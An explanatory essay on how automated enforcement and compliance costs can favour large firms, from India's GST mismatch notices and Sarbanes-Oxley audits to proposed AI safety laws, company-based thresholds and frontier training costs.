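# Automated Enforcement, Compliance Costs and the Advantage of Large Firms, from Tax Reporting to AI Safety Rules

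## How automated enforcement works and why small firms may pay more for it

Governments increasingly use software to check whether businesses obey rules, either before human inspectors get involved or instead of them. This is called algorithmic enforcement. Tax authorities match sellers' invoices with buyers', transport regulators read electronic logs of truckers' hours, and other agencies run statistical models on company filings to decide whom to investigate. Firms bear part of the cost because they have to produce the data. That cost may fall hardest on small firms and so protect large ones from competition. AI safety rules raise the same concern. Some governments now require companies that build AI models to test them, document the results and submit to audits. If that work costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, rules aimed at the biggest AI companies could shield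 them from competition.

The word "algorithmic" covers two different arrangements. In algorithmic enforcement, the state runs the software. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), lists its uses: monitoring compliance, detecting possible breaches, choosing whom to inspect or audit, and gathering evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes two tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets. One learns from past cases to flag suspicious company filings, and the other looks for insider trading. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency tried a model that picks which facilities to inspect under a federal waste law, and detection of violations improved by 47 percent. Tools like these probably add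 little to a law-abiding firm's costs, since they can run largely on records the agency already holds. Invoice matching and driving logs add more, because the firm has to buy a system and keep supplying it with data.

Other laws require someone to test the firm's own software. An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an algorithm or AI system against a stated standard, done by the developer, a regulator or an outside party. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) gives an example of the law requiring changes to a firm's own system, the settlement that the US Justice Department announced with Meta in June 2022 over housing advertisements on Facebook. Meta had to stop using traits such as race and gender to target the ads and develop a replacement that did not discriminate. The fine was $115,054, the legal maximum,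 so the engineering presumably cost more. AI safety duties also belong to this group and center on model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities.

Governments have checked taxes and company accounts for far longer than they have checked AI models, so much of the argument about AI rules relies on analogies to those older fields. These analogies are useful only to the extent that compliance costs are similar.

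### One enforcement cycle

India's goods and services tax illustrates the steps of a machine check. For each tax period, a firm files a statement of its sales and a return showing the tax it is paying. It submits both through a common government portal, in formats the tax authority prescribes. Before December 2022, a firm could report more sales in the statement than it paid tax on in the return without receiving a standard electronic notice. The Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs' *Notification No. 26/2022* (2022) amended the rules to address this gap.

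The portal now compares the two filings for every period. When the tax on the declared sales exceeds the tax paid by more than a preset limit, it issues a notice, according to Taxmann's *New Online Compliance Pertaining to Liability Appearing in GSTR-1 & GSTR-3B* (2023). No official writes this notice, and the first part of its template, reproduced in GST Gyaan's *Form GST DRC-01B*, is labelled "System Generated". The firm then has seven days to pay the difference with interest or to explain it online, under the rule text in *Manner of dealing with difference in liability*, a page of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. An officer decides whether the explanation is acceptable, which is the first step that involves an official. If the officer rejects it, or if the firm neither pays nor explains, the state can recover the money. In the second case the firm also cannot file its next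 sales statement, under the amendment text in GSTZen's *Seeks to make fifth amendment (2022) to CGST Rules* (2022).

The seven days are the same for a conglomerate with a tax department and for a shopkeeper who does the books at night.

This Indian check compares two of a firm's own filings. Electronic invoicing goes further by matching the seller's record of a sale with the buyer's. Waseem (2025) points out in *When Enforcement Goes Digital* that this catches a cheat automatically only if the trading partner reports honestly, because two firms that agree on a false invoice produce matching records. Honest firms also get flagged. In Uganda, sellers and buyers reported different values in 79 percent of the monthly records for pairs of trading firms, and Waseem says such mismatches often come from reporting errors rather than evasion. If the authority follows up on a mismatch, somebody at each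 firm has to look up the transaction and write a reply.

### Fixed costs, variable costs and the size of the firm

Compliance cost is what a firm spends, in money and staff time, to meet a rule and prove that it has done so. The OECD's guidance for governments (2014) also counts what the state spends on administration and enforcement, which makes sense for judging whether a rule is worth having. For comparing a small firm with a large one, only the firm's own spending matters, and the OECD's categories cover it well: learning the rule and planning for it, staff time, overheads, equipment and software, materials, and outside services.

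Some of these costs are fixed, so they do not grow with the firm's output. The firm buys or adapts a reporting system, connects it to its accounts, pays a lawyer to explain the rule, and goes through its first audit. Other costs grow with sales, such as entering a record for each transaction and correcting records that do not match. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) gives the example of a rule requiring employers to keep a file on each new hire. Collecting the information takes perhaps thirty minutes per person, so this cost rises with the number of hires. Learning the rule, designing the form, training staff and checking that they use it cost roughly the same for five hires as for five hundred.

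Bradford writes the total cost as a fixed amount plus a part that depends on size, and divides by size to get the average. With F for the fixed cost, S for yearly sales and v for the variable cost per unit of sales, the burden as a share of sales is

**burden = F/S + v**

As sales grow, F/S shrinks toward zero and the compliance cost as a share of sales approaches v. For example, a hypothetical rule might have a fixed cost of 50,000 and a variable cost of 0.2 percent of sales, and apply to two firms that each earned a profit of 8 percent of sales before the rule arrived.

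| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Fixed cost | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Variable cost | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cost | 51,000 | 150,000 |
| Burden as share of sales | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| Profit before the rule | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Profit after the rule | −11,000 | 3,850,000 |

The large firm pays almost three times as much with little effect on its profit, while the small firm makes a loss. With these numbers, a firm breaks even at sales of about 641,000, and any firm with lower sales loses its whole margin. Economists call such a cost regressive because it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, or of its tax bill, than of a large firm's.

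The result depends heavily on F, which may be smaller than it looks. If the 50,000 is a one-time purchase that lasts five years, the small firm's burden drops to 2.2 percent of sales and it stays in profit. If a software vendor builds the system once and rents it out for 5,000 a year, the burden is 1.2 percent. Bradford notes that small firms already gain economies of scale this way, for instance by buying standardized pension plans, although vendors usually charge the same price over a range of firm sizes, so some fixed cost remains. Other factors add to the large firm's advantage. It can hire a specialist to file reports full-time, which also lowers its cost per record. And as the International Growth Centre post *Digital VAT enforcement* notes, large firms often have accounting systems they can adapt, while a small business may have to hire an accountant for the first time.

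Audit rules for US public companies show the same pattern among real firms, and they resemble an AI audit more than invoice matching does. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires many listed companies to pay an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion averaged $1 million to $1.3 million in internal compliance costs. Companies above $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. In that survey, costs rise with company size, but much more slowly than revenue does.

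In the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, smaller companies paid much more in audit fees relative to revenue than larger ones. Fox News, citing a 2006 GAO study, reported that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies above $1 billion. A table in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows the figure falling with each size band in between. These are total audit fees, though, and a small company would pay proportionally more for an ordinary audit too.

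Compliance can take up a larger share of wages at mid-sized firms than at the smallest ones. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimate that the average American firm spent between 1.34 and 3.33 percent of its wage bill on work to comply with all regulations from 2002 to 2014. The share is highest at firms of around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Small firms probably have a lower share partly because many rules exempt the smallest ones. Bradford warns that these exemptions make a simple comparison of large and small firms nearly meaningless, because the two groups face different rules. He is also wary of surveys, because companies that report their own costs to a government have good reason to exaggerate.

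The standard argument for such exemptions is based on fixed costs. Bradford reasons that a rule's benefit starts near zero and grows with the activity it regulates, while its cost starts at F. If the benefit is worth b per unit of sales, the rule does more harm than good when applied to any firm with sales below F/(b − v). With the numbers above and a benefit of 1 percent of sales, that threshold is 6.25 million. The legal scholar Richard Pierce objects that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that rules exist to prevent. Bradford answers that this moves the threshold but does not remove it as long as there is a fixed cost. His answer assumes that the harm shrinks toward zero as firms get smaller, so it fails where a very small firm can do very great damage.

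### Burden, exit and concentration

People who argue that a rule puts a heavier burden on small firms often also claim that it causes small firms to close or keeps new ones from opening, and that it makes the market more concentrated, meaning that a few large firms make a larger share of sales. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence, even if the rule does burden small firms more.

A heavier burden does not necessarily force a small firm to close. Its margin may be large enough to absorb the cost, the owner may do the paperwork in the evenings, or customers may accept a higher price. Raising prices is harder when large rivals bear only 0.3 percent and have little need to raise theirs, and easier when the small firm sells something they do not. Lost entry is even harder to detect than closures, because a firm that never opened leaves no record. Congress exempted young, fast-growing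 companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley auditor requirement in 2012, partly to encourage more of them to list on the stock market. GAO found that the exempt companies saved money but called the effect on the number of new listings unclear. RAND researchers reported in 2006 that the law's costs had prompted more small companies to return to private ownership, where they were no longer subject to the rule but had not closed.

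The exit of small firms may barely change market concentration. If a hundred firms with 0.01 percent of the market each close, the remaining firms gain one percentage point in total, and some of that may go to other small firms. Losing one mid-sized challenger with 5 percent could matter more. The hump in compliance costs at 500 employees therefore has some importance, because a rule that spares the smallest firms but burdens those closest to challenging the leaders might help the leaders more than a rule that burdens the smallest firms most.

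In theory, compliance costs that fall with scale can deter entry and foster concentration, while costs that rise with scale give firms a reason to stay small, according to a brief on the work of Trebbi and his coauthors from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper, reports that the share of US wages going to compliance tasks rose from 4.0 percent in 2012 to 4.2 percent in 2024. Its economists associate the increase with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the share of workers employed by young firms, but this is a correlation across states, and other factors can also reduce start-ups.

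The main difficulty in this field is separating a rule's effects from everything else that happens in an economy. Most studies compare firms that a rule newly covers with similar firms whose situation stayed the same, measuring both groups before and after the rule takes effect. They subtract the second group's change from the first group's and attribute the difference to the rule, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

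One such study, cited by GAO, found that between 2004 and 2007 audit fees rose more than 50 percent for companies in the year they lost their Sarbanes-Oxley exemption, and about 8 percent for companies that the requirement already covered. The difference of about 42 percentage points is the estimated effect of the requirement. It is probably too high, because companies lose the exemption by growing, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. GAO's own analysis of 96 companies from 2019 to 2023 controlled for revenue and found fees 19 percent higher without the exemption. Auditing standards had also become lighter in 2007, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. The typical company's fee rose by $219,000 in the year it lost the exemption and then roughly leveled off.

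If the two groups compete with each other, a rule may drive customers from the firms it covers to the firms it does not. The control group then gains from the rule, so the gap between the groups is larger than the damage to the covered firms.

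## The view that compliance costs entrench large firms

Many investors in start-ups, and think tanks that favor free markets, argue that regulation tends to protect the companies lawmakers want to restrain. They reason that the fixed costs of compliance are hardest on a newcomer, which has to pay them before it has sold much. In their account, investors therefore fund fewer newcomers, so the incumbents face less competition and can charge more. The incumbents then lobby to keep the rules that helped them.

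Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Little Tech Agenda*, where "Little Tech" means start-ups. They argue that companies that have made it to the top "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. The two run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes money when the start-ups it owns shares in grow, so they have a direct stake in keeping start-ups' compliance costs low. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* objects that the agenda is a fight against the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whose cases over false claims about AI could hurt the firm's investments.

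### Paying before there is revenue

R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* gives two hypothetical examples of compliance costs for a start-up with sales of $10 million. In one, a compliance bill of $2 million takes 20 percent of its revenue. In the milder one, the start-up spends $500,000 a year, or 5 percent of revenue, on three compliance specialists and the systems they need. The difference matters a lot, since many firms could survive the smaller bill.

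R Street, a think tank that generally trusts markets over regulators, prefers that lawmakers hold firms liable for harm rather than prescribe their monitoring systems and staff. Liability would probably lower the fixed cost of compliance but not eliminate it, because a start-up would still have to find out what a court expects of it. R Street analyst Adam Thierer (2025) argued in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Congress should hold off on AI rules for a while.

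Some of the cost is staff time. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, describes this burden. He used to work at Meta, where the policy team grew to several hundred people, while some of the start-ups he now works with have no policy staff or in-house lawyer. Besides paying the auditor's fee, a start-up being audited has to spend staff time setting up meetings, finding documents and explaining its procedures to the auditor. Perault also objects to impact assessments that make a developer predict harmful uses long after release. He says that he can't be certain how various rules would affect start-ups, and suggests trying them out and collecting data first.

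If several governments write their own rules, a start-up may pay the fixed cost several times. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune makes this argument against American state laws. A tool for screening job applicants may have to meet California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent audits, and each law has its own definitions. The commentary concludes that state legislators have "built a moat around incumbents" and asks Congress to replace the state laws with one national standard. It opens with PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per project and later closed. One company's closure is weak evidence about the rules, because start-ups fail for many reasons.

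The commentary also cites an estimate by Harvard Kennedy School researchers that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs would cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. That 20-point drop implies that the start-up was already spending about 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up spending 1 percent would lose only two points. Good data on what start-ups pay is scarce, and *The Evidence Gap*, published on Andreessen Horowitz's own site, says that judges weighing the costs of state laws against their benefits almost never have it.

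On this view, investors react to compliance costs that come before revenue, and the effect could be larger than one start-up's bill suggests because most start-ups fail. If one in ten reaches the market and all ten must spend $1 million on compliance before release, investors spend $10 million on compliance for every start-up that succeeds, and that start-up has to earn it back. If the duty applies only when a company releases a product, the nine failures never pay, and the cost per success falls to $1 million.

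This view assumes that newcomers and incumbents have the same duties, but lawmakers can exempt newcomers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose laws that would cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses, and so exempt smaller developers by design.

Andreessen Horowitz supports exemptions for small companies but argues that legislators keep basing them on the wrong measure. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, point out that a small team may raise a lot of money and spend most of it on training a model, so a threshold based on training compute or training cost could treat it like a large company. They also think the cost of a model can't be determined when several companies contributed to it. They estimate that the final training run of one DeepSeek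 model built on Meta's Llama probably cost less than $1,000, but that the total is closer to $1 billion if it includes all the related research at both companies. They prefer a revenue threshold and mention a Texas proposal that sets one at $100 billion.

A statute could solve much of the counting problem by saying whose spending counts. A start-up that spends $100 million of its own money on training is a harder case, but revenue may be the wrong measure for it. If it had sales of $10 million, R Street's $2 million compliance cost would be 20 percent of its revenue but only 2 percent of its training budget. A revenue threshold can also exempt leading developers. In 2025 a threshold of $100 billion would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, which were training some of the most capable models in the world.

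Exemptions also give firms a reason to stay small. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) cites studies in which companies cluster just below the size at which they would lose regulatory relief. It recommends phasing relief out more slowly, so that a growing firm doesn't face the full cost of compliance before it is large enough to spread it.

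### How a costly rule can raise an incumbent's profits

A rule that costs small firms more than a large one still costs the large firm something, so the large firm may not come out ahead. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when a firm gains from raising its rivals' costs. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and hopes to make the money back later, this strategy can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

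Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones, each too small to affect the price. Suppose that the small firms can make any quantity at a cost of 10 per unit, so competition among them holds the price at 10. The incumbent's unit cost is 6, and it earns 4 per unit. A new rule then raises the small firms' unit cost by 3 and the incumbent's by 1. What happens to the incumbent depends on what sets the price:

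| What sets the price | Small firms' unit cost | Price | Incumbent's unit cost | Incumbent's profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule: small firms | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Small firms | 13 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| A large rival whose cost also rises by 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| A free AI model that keeps the price at or below 10.5 | 13 | 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Small firms, exempt from the rule | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

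When the small firms set the price, it rises by 3 and the incumbent earns 2 more on every unit it sells. The incumbent could lose up to a third of its sales to the higher price before its total profit fell below the old level. The small firms break even before and after the rule, so none of them has to close. If the small firms are exempt, the price does not rise and the incumbent has to absorb its own compliance cost.

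In the rows where a large rival or a free model sets the price, the small firms can't cover their costs and have to leave the market. The incumbent may still benefit by picking up their customers. With the price at 10.5, it needs to sell about 14 percent more than before to make up for the thinner margin, which may be difficult if some of those customers switch to the free model.

A price rise of the full 3 is the extreme case. Small firms usually find it harder to make more as they expand, and customers buy less when prices go up. If the incumbent keeps its output the same, the model gives a price rise of

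**Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / (ε_s(1 − σ)))**

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, σ is the incumbent's market share, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to price. Take an incumbent with 60 percent of the market and an ε_s of 2. If customers respond weakly (ε = 0.5), the price rises by 1.85 and the incumbent gains 0.85 per unit. If they respond strongly (ε = 2), the price rises by only 0.86, which is less than the incumbent's own extra cost of 1, so it loses money.

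A further problem with the argument about AI rules is that it is mostly about fixed costs, while the traditional theory, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, is about variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs a small firm to serve one more customer, so a firm that is already in the market has no reason to raise its price. Unlike in Salop and Scheffman's version, the incumbent therefore gains only if the cost makes some rivals leave or keeps new ones out. Suppose a duty costs every developer 3 million a year. An entrant that expects to sell a million units needs a price 3 higher to make entry worthwhile, while an incumbent that sells three million units pays 1 per unit. If the threat of new entrants was holding the price down, the incumbent can now raise it by up to 3 without attracting any.

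It's not clear that small firms set the price of AI. A second R Street Institute article, on AI safety rules, reports that the lead in AI models has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. R Street thinks this pressure gives the incumbents a motive to seek regulation. But if most of the pressure comes from other large companies, a rule that costs them all about the same amount won't relieve it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what incumbents can charge, and a national law may not reach a foreign developer that releases one. The theory fits better if a rule stops companies from releasing open-weight models, or if start-ups are the ones undercutting the leaders.

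### Why incumbents might want the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. He thought control over who may enter was worth more to an industry than subsidies, because new firms will enter to claim a share of a subsidy. By then, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though thousands of applicants asked for licenses every year.

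Stigler also tested the idea on state truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from railroads. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, trains carried freight farther and so competed less with trucks, and roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link with rail distances fits railroad influence, but the link with roads would also be expected if officials were trying to protect their highways.

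Some of Stigler's evidence shows regulation favoring small firms. He thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received the equivalent of 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. By the same logic, legislators may well exempt small AI companies.

Many later scholars think Stigler went too far. An article in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his essay's weaknesses, and Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that the essay never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The economist Sam Peltzman has a milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can be good for health or safety overall and still favor large firms, as when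 regulators require expensive trials before a company can sell a new drug. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that anyone lobbied for the rule.

R Street applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold liquor illegally. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the sincere Baptists, and their concerns give cover to companies that want to burden their competitors. R Street also mentions that companies may join the debate because they expect harsher rules if they stay out. A company with that motive would push for mild rules, which do little to keep out competitors.

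Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) explains why AI may be unusually prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three of its reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The knowledge gap is the reason most directly tied to compliance costs. If regulators rely on the leading developers to tell them what a good safety test looks like, the law may end up requiring what those developers already do. Complying would then cost them almost nothing extra, while other firms would have to build the same practices from scratch.

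Some people who want strong regulation share part of this worry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes close oversight of the most advanced AI, accepts that only large labs might be able to bear heavy compliance costs. It suggests lighter duties for less capable models, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

Other critics of the AI industry fear nearly the opposite kind of capture. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes most AI safety efforts as voluntary and industry-led, and says they brought governments and technology companies closer together. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that companies would use their influence to get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)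 notes that OpenAI has warned that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security.

These two fears lead to different predictions about what the largest developers will lobby for. If costly duties protect these companies, they should support the duties and oppose exemptions for smaller rivals, but if the critics who fear weak rules are right, the companies should mostly fight the duties themselves.

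## The view that AI safety rules can be confined to companies able to pay

Someone can accept that compliance costs weigh more on small firms and still support safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable general models), because a law can exempt small firms. Supporters argue that the most capable models pose the most serious risks and that only a few companies can afford to train them, so lawmakers can limit the duties to those companies. They argue that testing and reporting would add little to what these companies already spend. On this view, paperwork doesn't keep start-ups out, because they need chips and researchers long before they need compliance staff.

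Hacking tests give some support to the idea that the most capable models are also the most dangerous. In July 2026 the UK and US government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that it achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network it completed the attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get out of them.

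### What training at the frontier costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, estimates that it cost $490 million to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In an earlier study of 45 leading models, Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for a final training run multiplied by 2.4 each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a frontier training run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion.

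*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, starts from a similar figure, $1.5 billion for 2026. It assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much compute each year while the cost per unit of compute falls 10 to 25 percent. The cost of a run then roughly doubles every year, reaching $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. Small changes in those rates would change the 2030 figure a lot.

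The final training run accounts for only part of what a developer spends on compute. Most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute to serve its users. Computing and related infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports.

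Smaller developers of general models spend far less. Epoch AI has compared Anthropic with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports. The last two rows of the table apply R Street's hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million a year to each company, after scaling part-year figures up to a full year.

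| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| $2 million as share of yearly revenue | 0.04% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| $2 million as share of yearly research compute | 0.05% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

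The bill would be very small for Anthropic, and even one ten times as large would take less than half a percent of its revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai could also pay, but the bill would take a share of their revenue more than 60 times as large as Anthropic's. So the supporters' claim about cost holds for the very largest developers but becomes weaker as a law covers smaller ones.

### Whether chips or paperwork keep newcomers out

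Even the largest developers worry about getting enough chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus named a shortage of compute as a significant risk, although the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in a single quarter. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that building a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front.

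A newcomer may still be able to get chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent it out, so paying for chips is probably harder than finding them. Staff cost less than compute, at least at the two Chinese companies. Staff made up 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 23 percent of Z.ai's, while research compute made up 45 and 59 percent, respectively. Data may be less of an obstacle than it was, since a newcomer can start from someone else's open-weight model.

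High chip costs don't make compliance costs harmless, because an entrant has to pay both. The burden depends on the size of the compliance cost relative to the rest of the project. Adding $2 million to a $1.5 billion training run raises the cost by about 0.1 percent, which is very unlikely to deter an investor willing to fund the run. But many newcomers take the cheaper route of adapting an open-weight model. According to the scenario analysis, the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models this way is falling from tens of millions of dollars toward single-digit millions. For a $5 million project, a $2 million duty would be a 40 percent increase. The argument that compute is the real barrier therefore holds only for companies training at the frontier, and a law that covered the $5 million project would make compliance one of its main costs.

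Much of the dispute with the start-up investors is also about laws other than frontier laws. The Fortune commentary criticized rules for tools that screen job applicants, but a frontier law would not apply to a company that builds such a tool on someone else's model.

### The case for regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with the investors that laws on how people use AI can be very burdensome. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users. It defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

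They also criticize laws that apply to particular models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a later amendment also required a training cost of at least $100 million. That same month OpenAI released o1, which owed its improvement more to "thinking" longer before it answers than to additional training compute. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math, yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

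Training compute is also getting harder to count. It is unclear whether the total should include work repeated when a failed run restarts from a saved copy, compute spent generating artificial training data, or compute used for learning after a model's release. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and a developer would have a reason to choose whatever accounting kept its model below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to check, which adds to the burden without making anyone safer.

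Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law applied to a company once it spends enough on AI. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation works product by product, which suits drugs that take years to develop and stay the same after they ship.

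Rules attached to a single model would also miss dangers that arise from the company as a whole. A developer might guard an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Several weaker models working together might do what none could do alone.

The most direct test would be to apply the law to any company whose model shows a dangerous ability, but this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public currently relies on developers to do so.

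Some exemptions make firms bunch up just under a size limit, but a spending threshold this high gives a growing company little reason to stay below it. Duties that cost $2 million to meet would take only 0.2 percent of a $1 billion research budget. This assumes that the duties are modest. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict they should be and describe a range from public disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants. Inspection of that kind could make crossing the threshold expensive even for a company with a billion dollars to spend.

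A company might try to get around the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for instance in banking and labor law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be easy to spot because so few companies spend close to the trigger amount.

### The California report on where to draw the line

California's governor asked for expert advice in the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support requiring developers to disclose how they test and secure their models. They expect disclosure to be fairly cheap because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. This is true mainly of the leading developers, so it matters which developers are exempt.

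One analysis sorts possible thresholds into four kinds and recommends choosing the one that fits the rule's purpose. A law meant to shelter start-ups might use headcount or revenue, while a law against misuse might use test results. The choice also affects how early a company knows the law applies to it.

| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
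| The developer | Staff or revenue | Before training | Misses small but influential AI companies |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Poor guide to risk, and dates quickly |
| The model | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know the number |

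Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size to decide which companies the rules cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had small staffs by the standards of big business, while a huge company in another industry could be covered just for experimenting with AI. They also warn against using training compute alone, and suggest that lawmakers use it, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. Outsiders should be able to check whether a company is covered, whoever makes that decision. An earlier New York AI law let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied.

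Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger addresses part of this criticism. It counts only spending on general AI, so it would cover Anthropic despite its small staff, but not a supermarket chain trying out chatbots. It doesn't solve the other problem Bommasani and colleagues raise, that a company with modest resources can build an influential model. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek.

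### Cheap models, contracts and moving lines

The DeepSeek problem has grown since 2025. According to the United Nations University (UNU), by March 2026 Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 25 points of the top US developers on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the standard rating formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of the time. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a wide range of governments and private groups could afford to build the leading open models.

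The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed, but it is still only months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, about level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Z.ai's total expenses in the first half of 2025 were $624 million at an annual rate, so the $1 billion trigger would have exempted it then, though its spending may have grown since.

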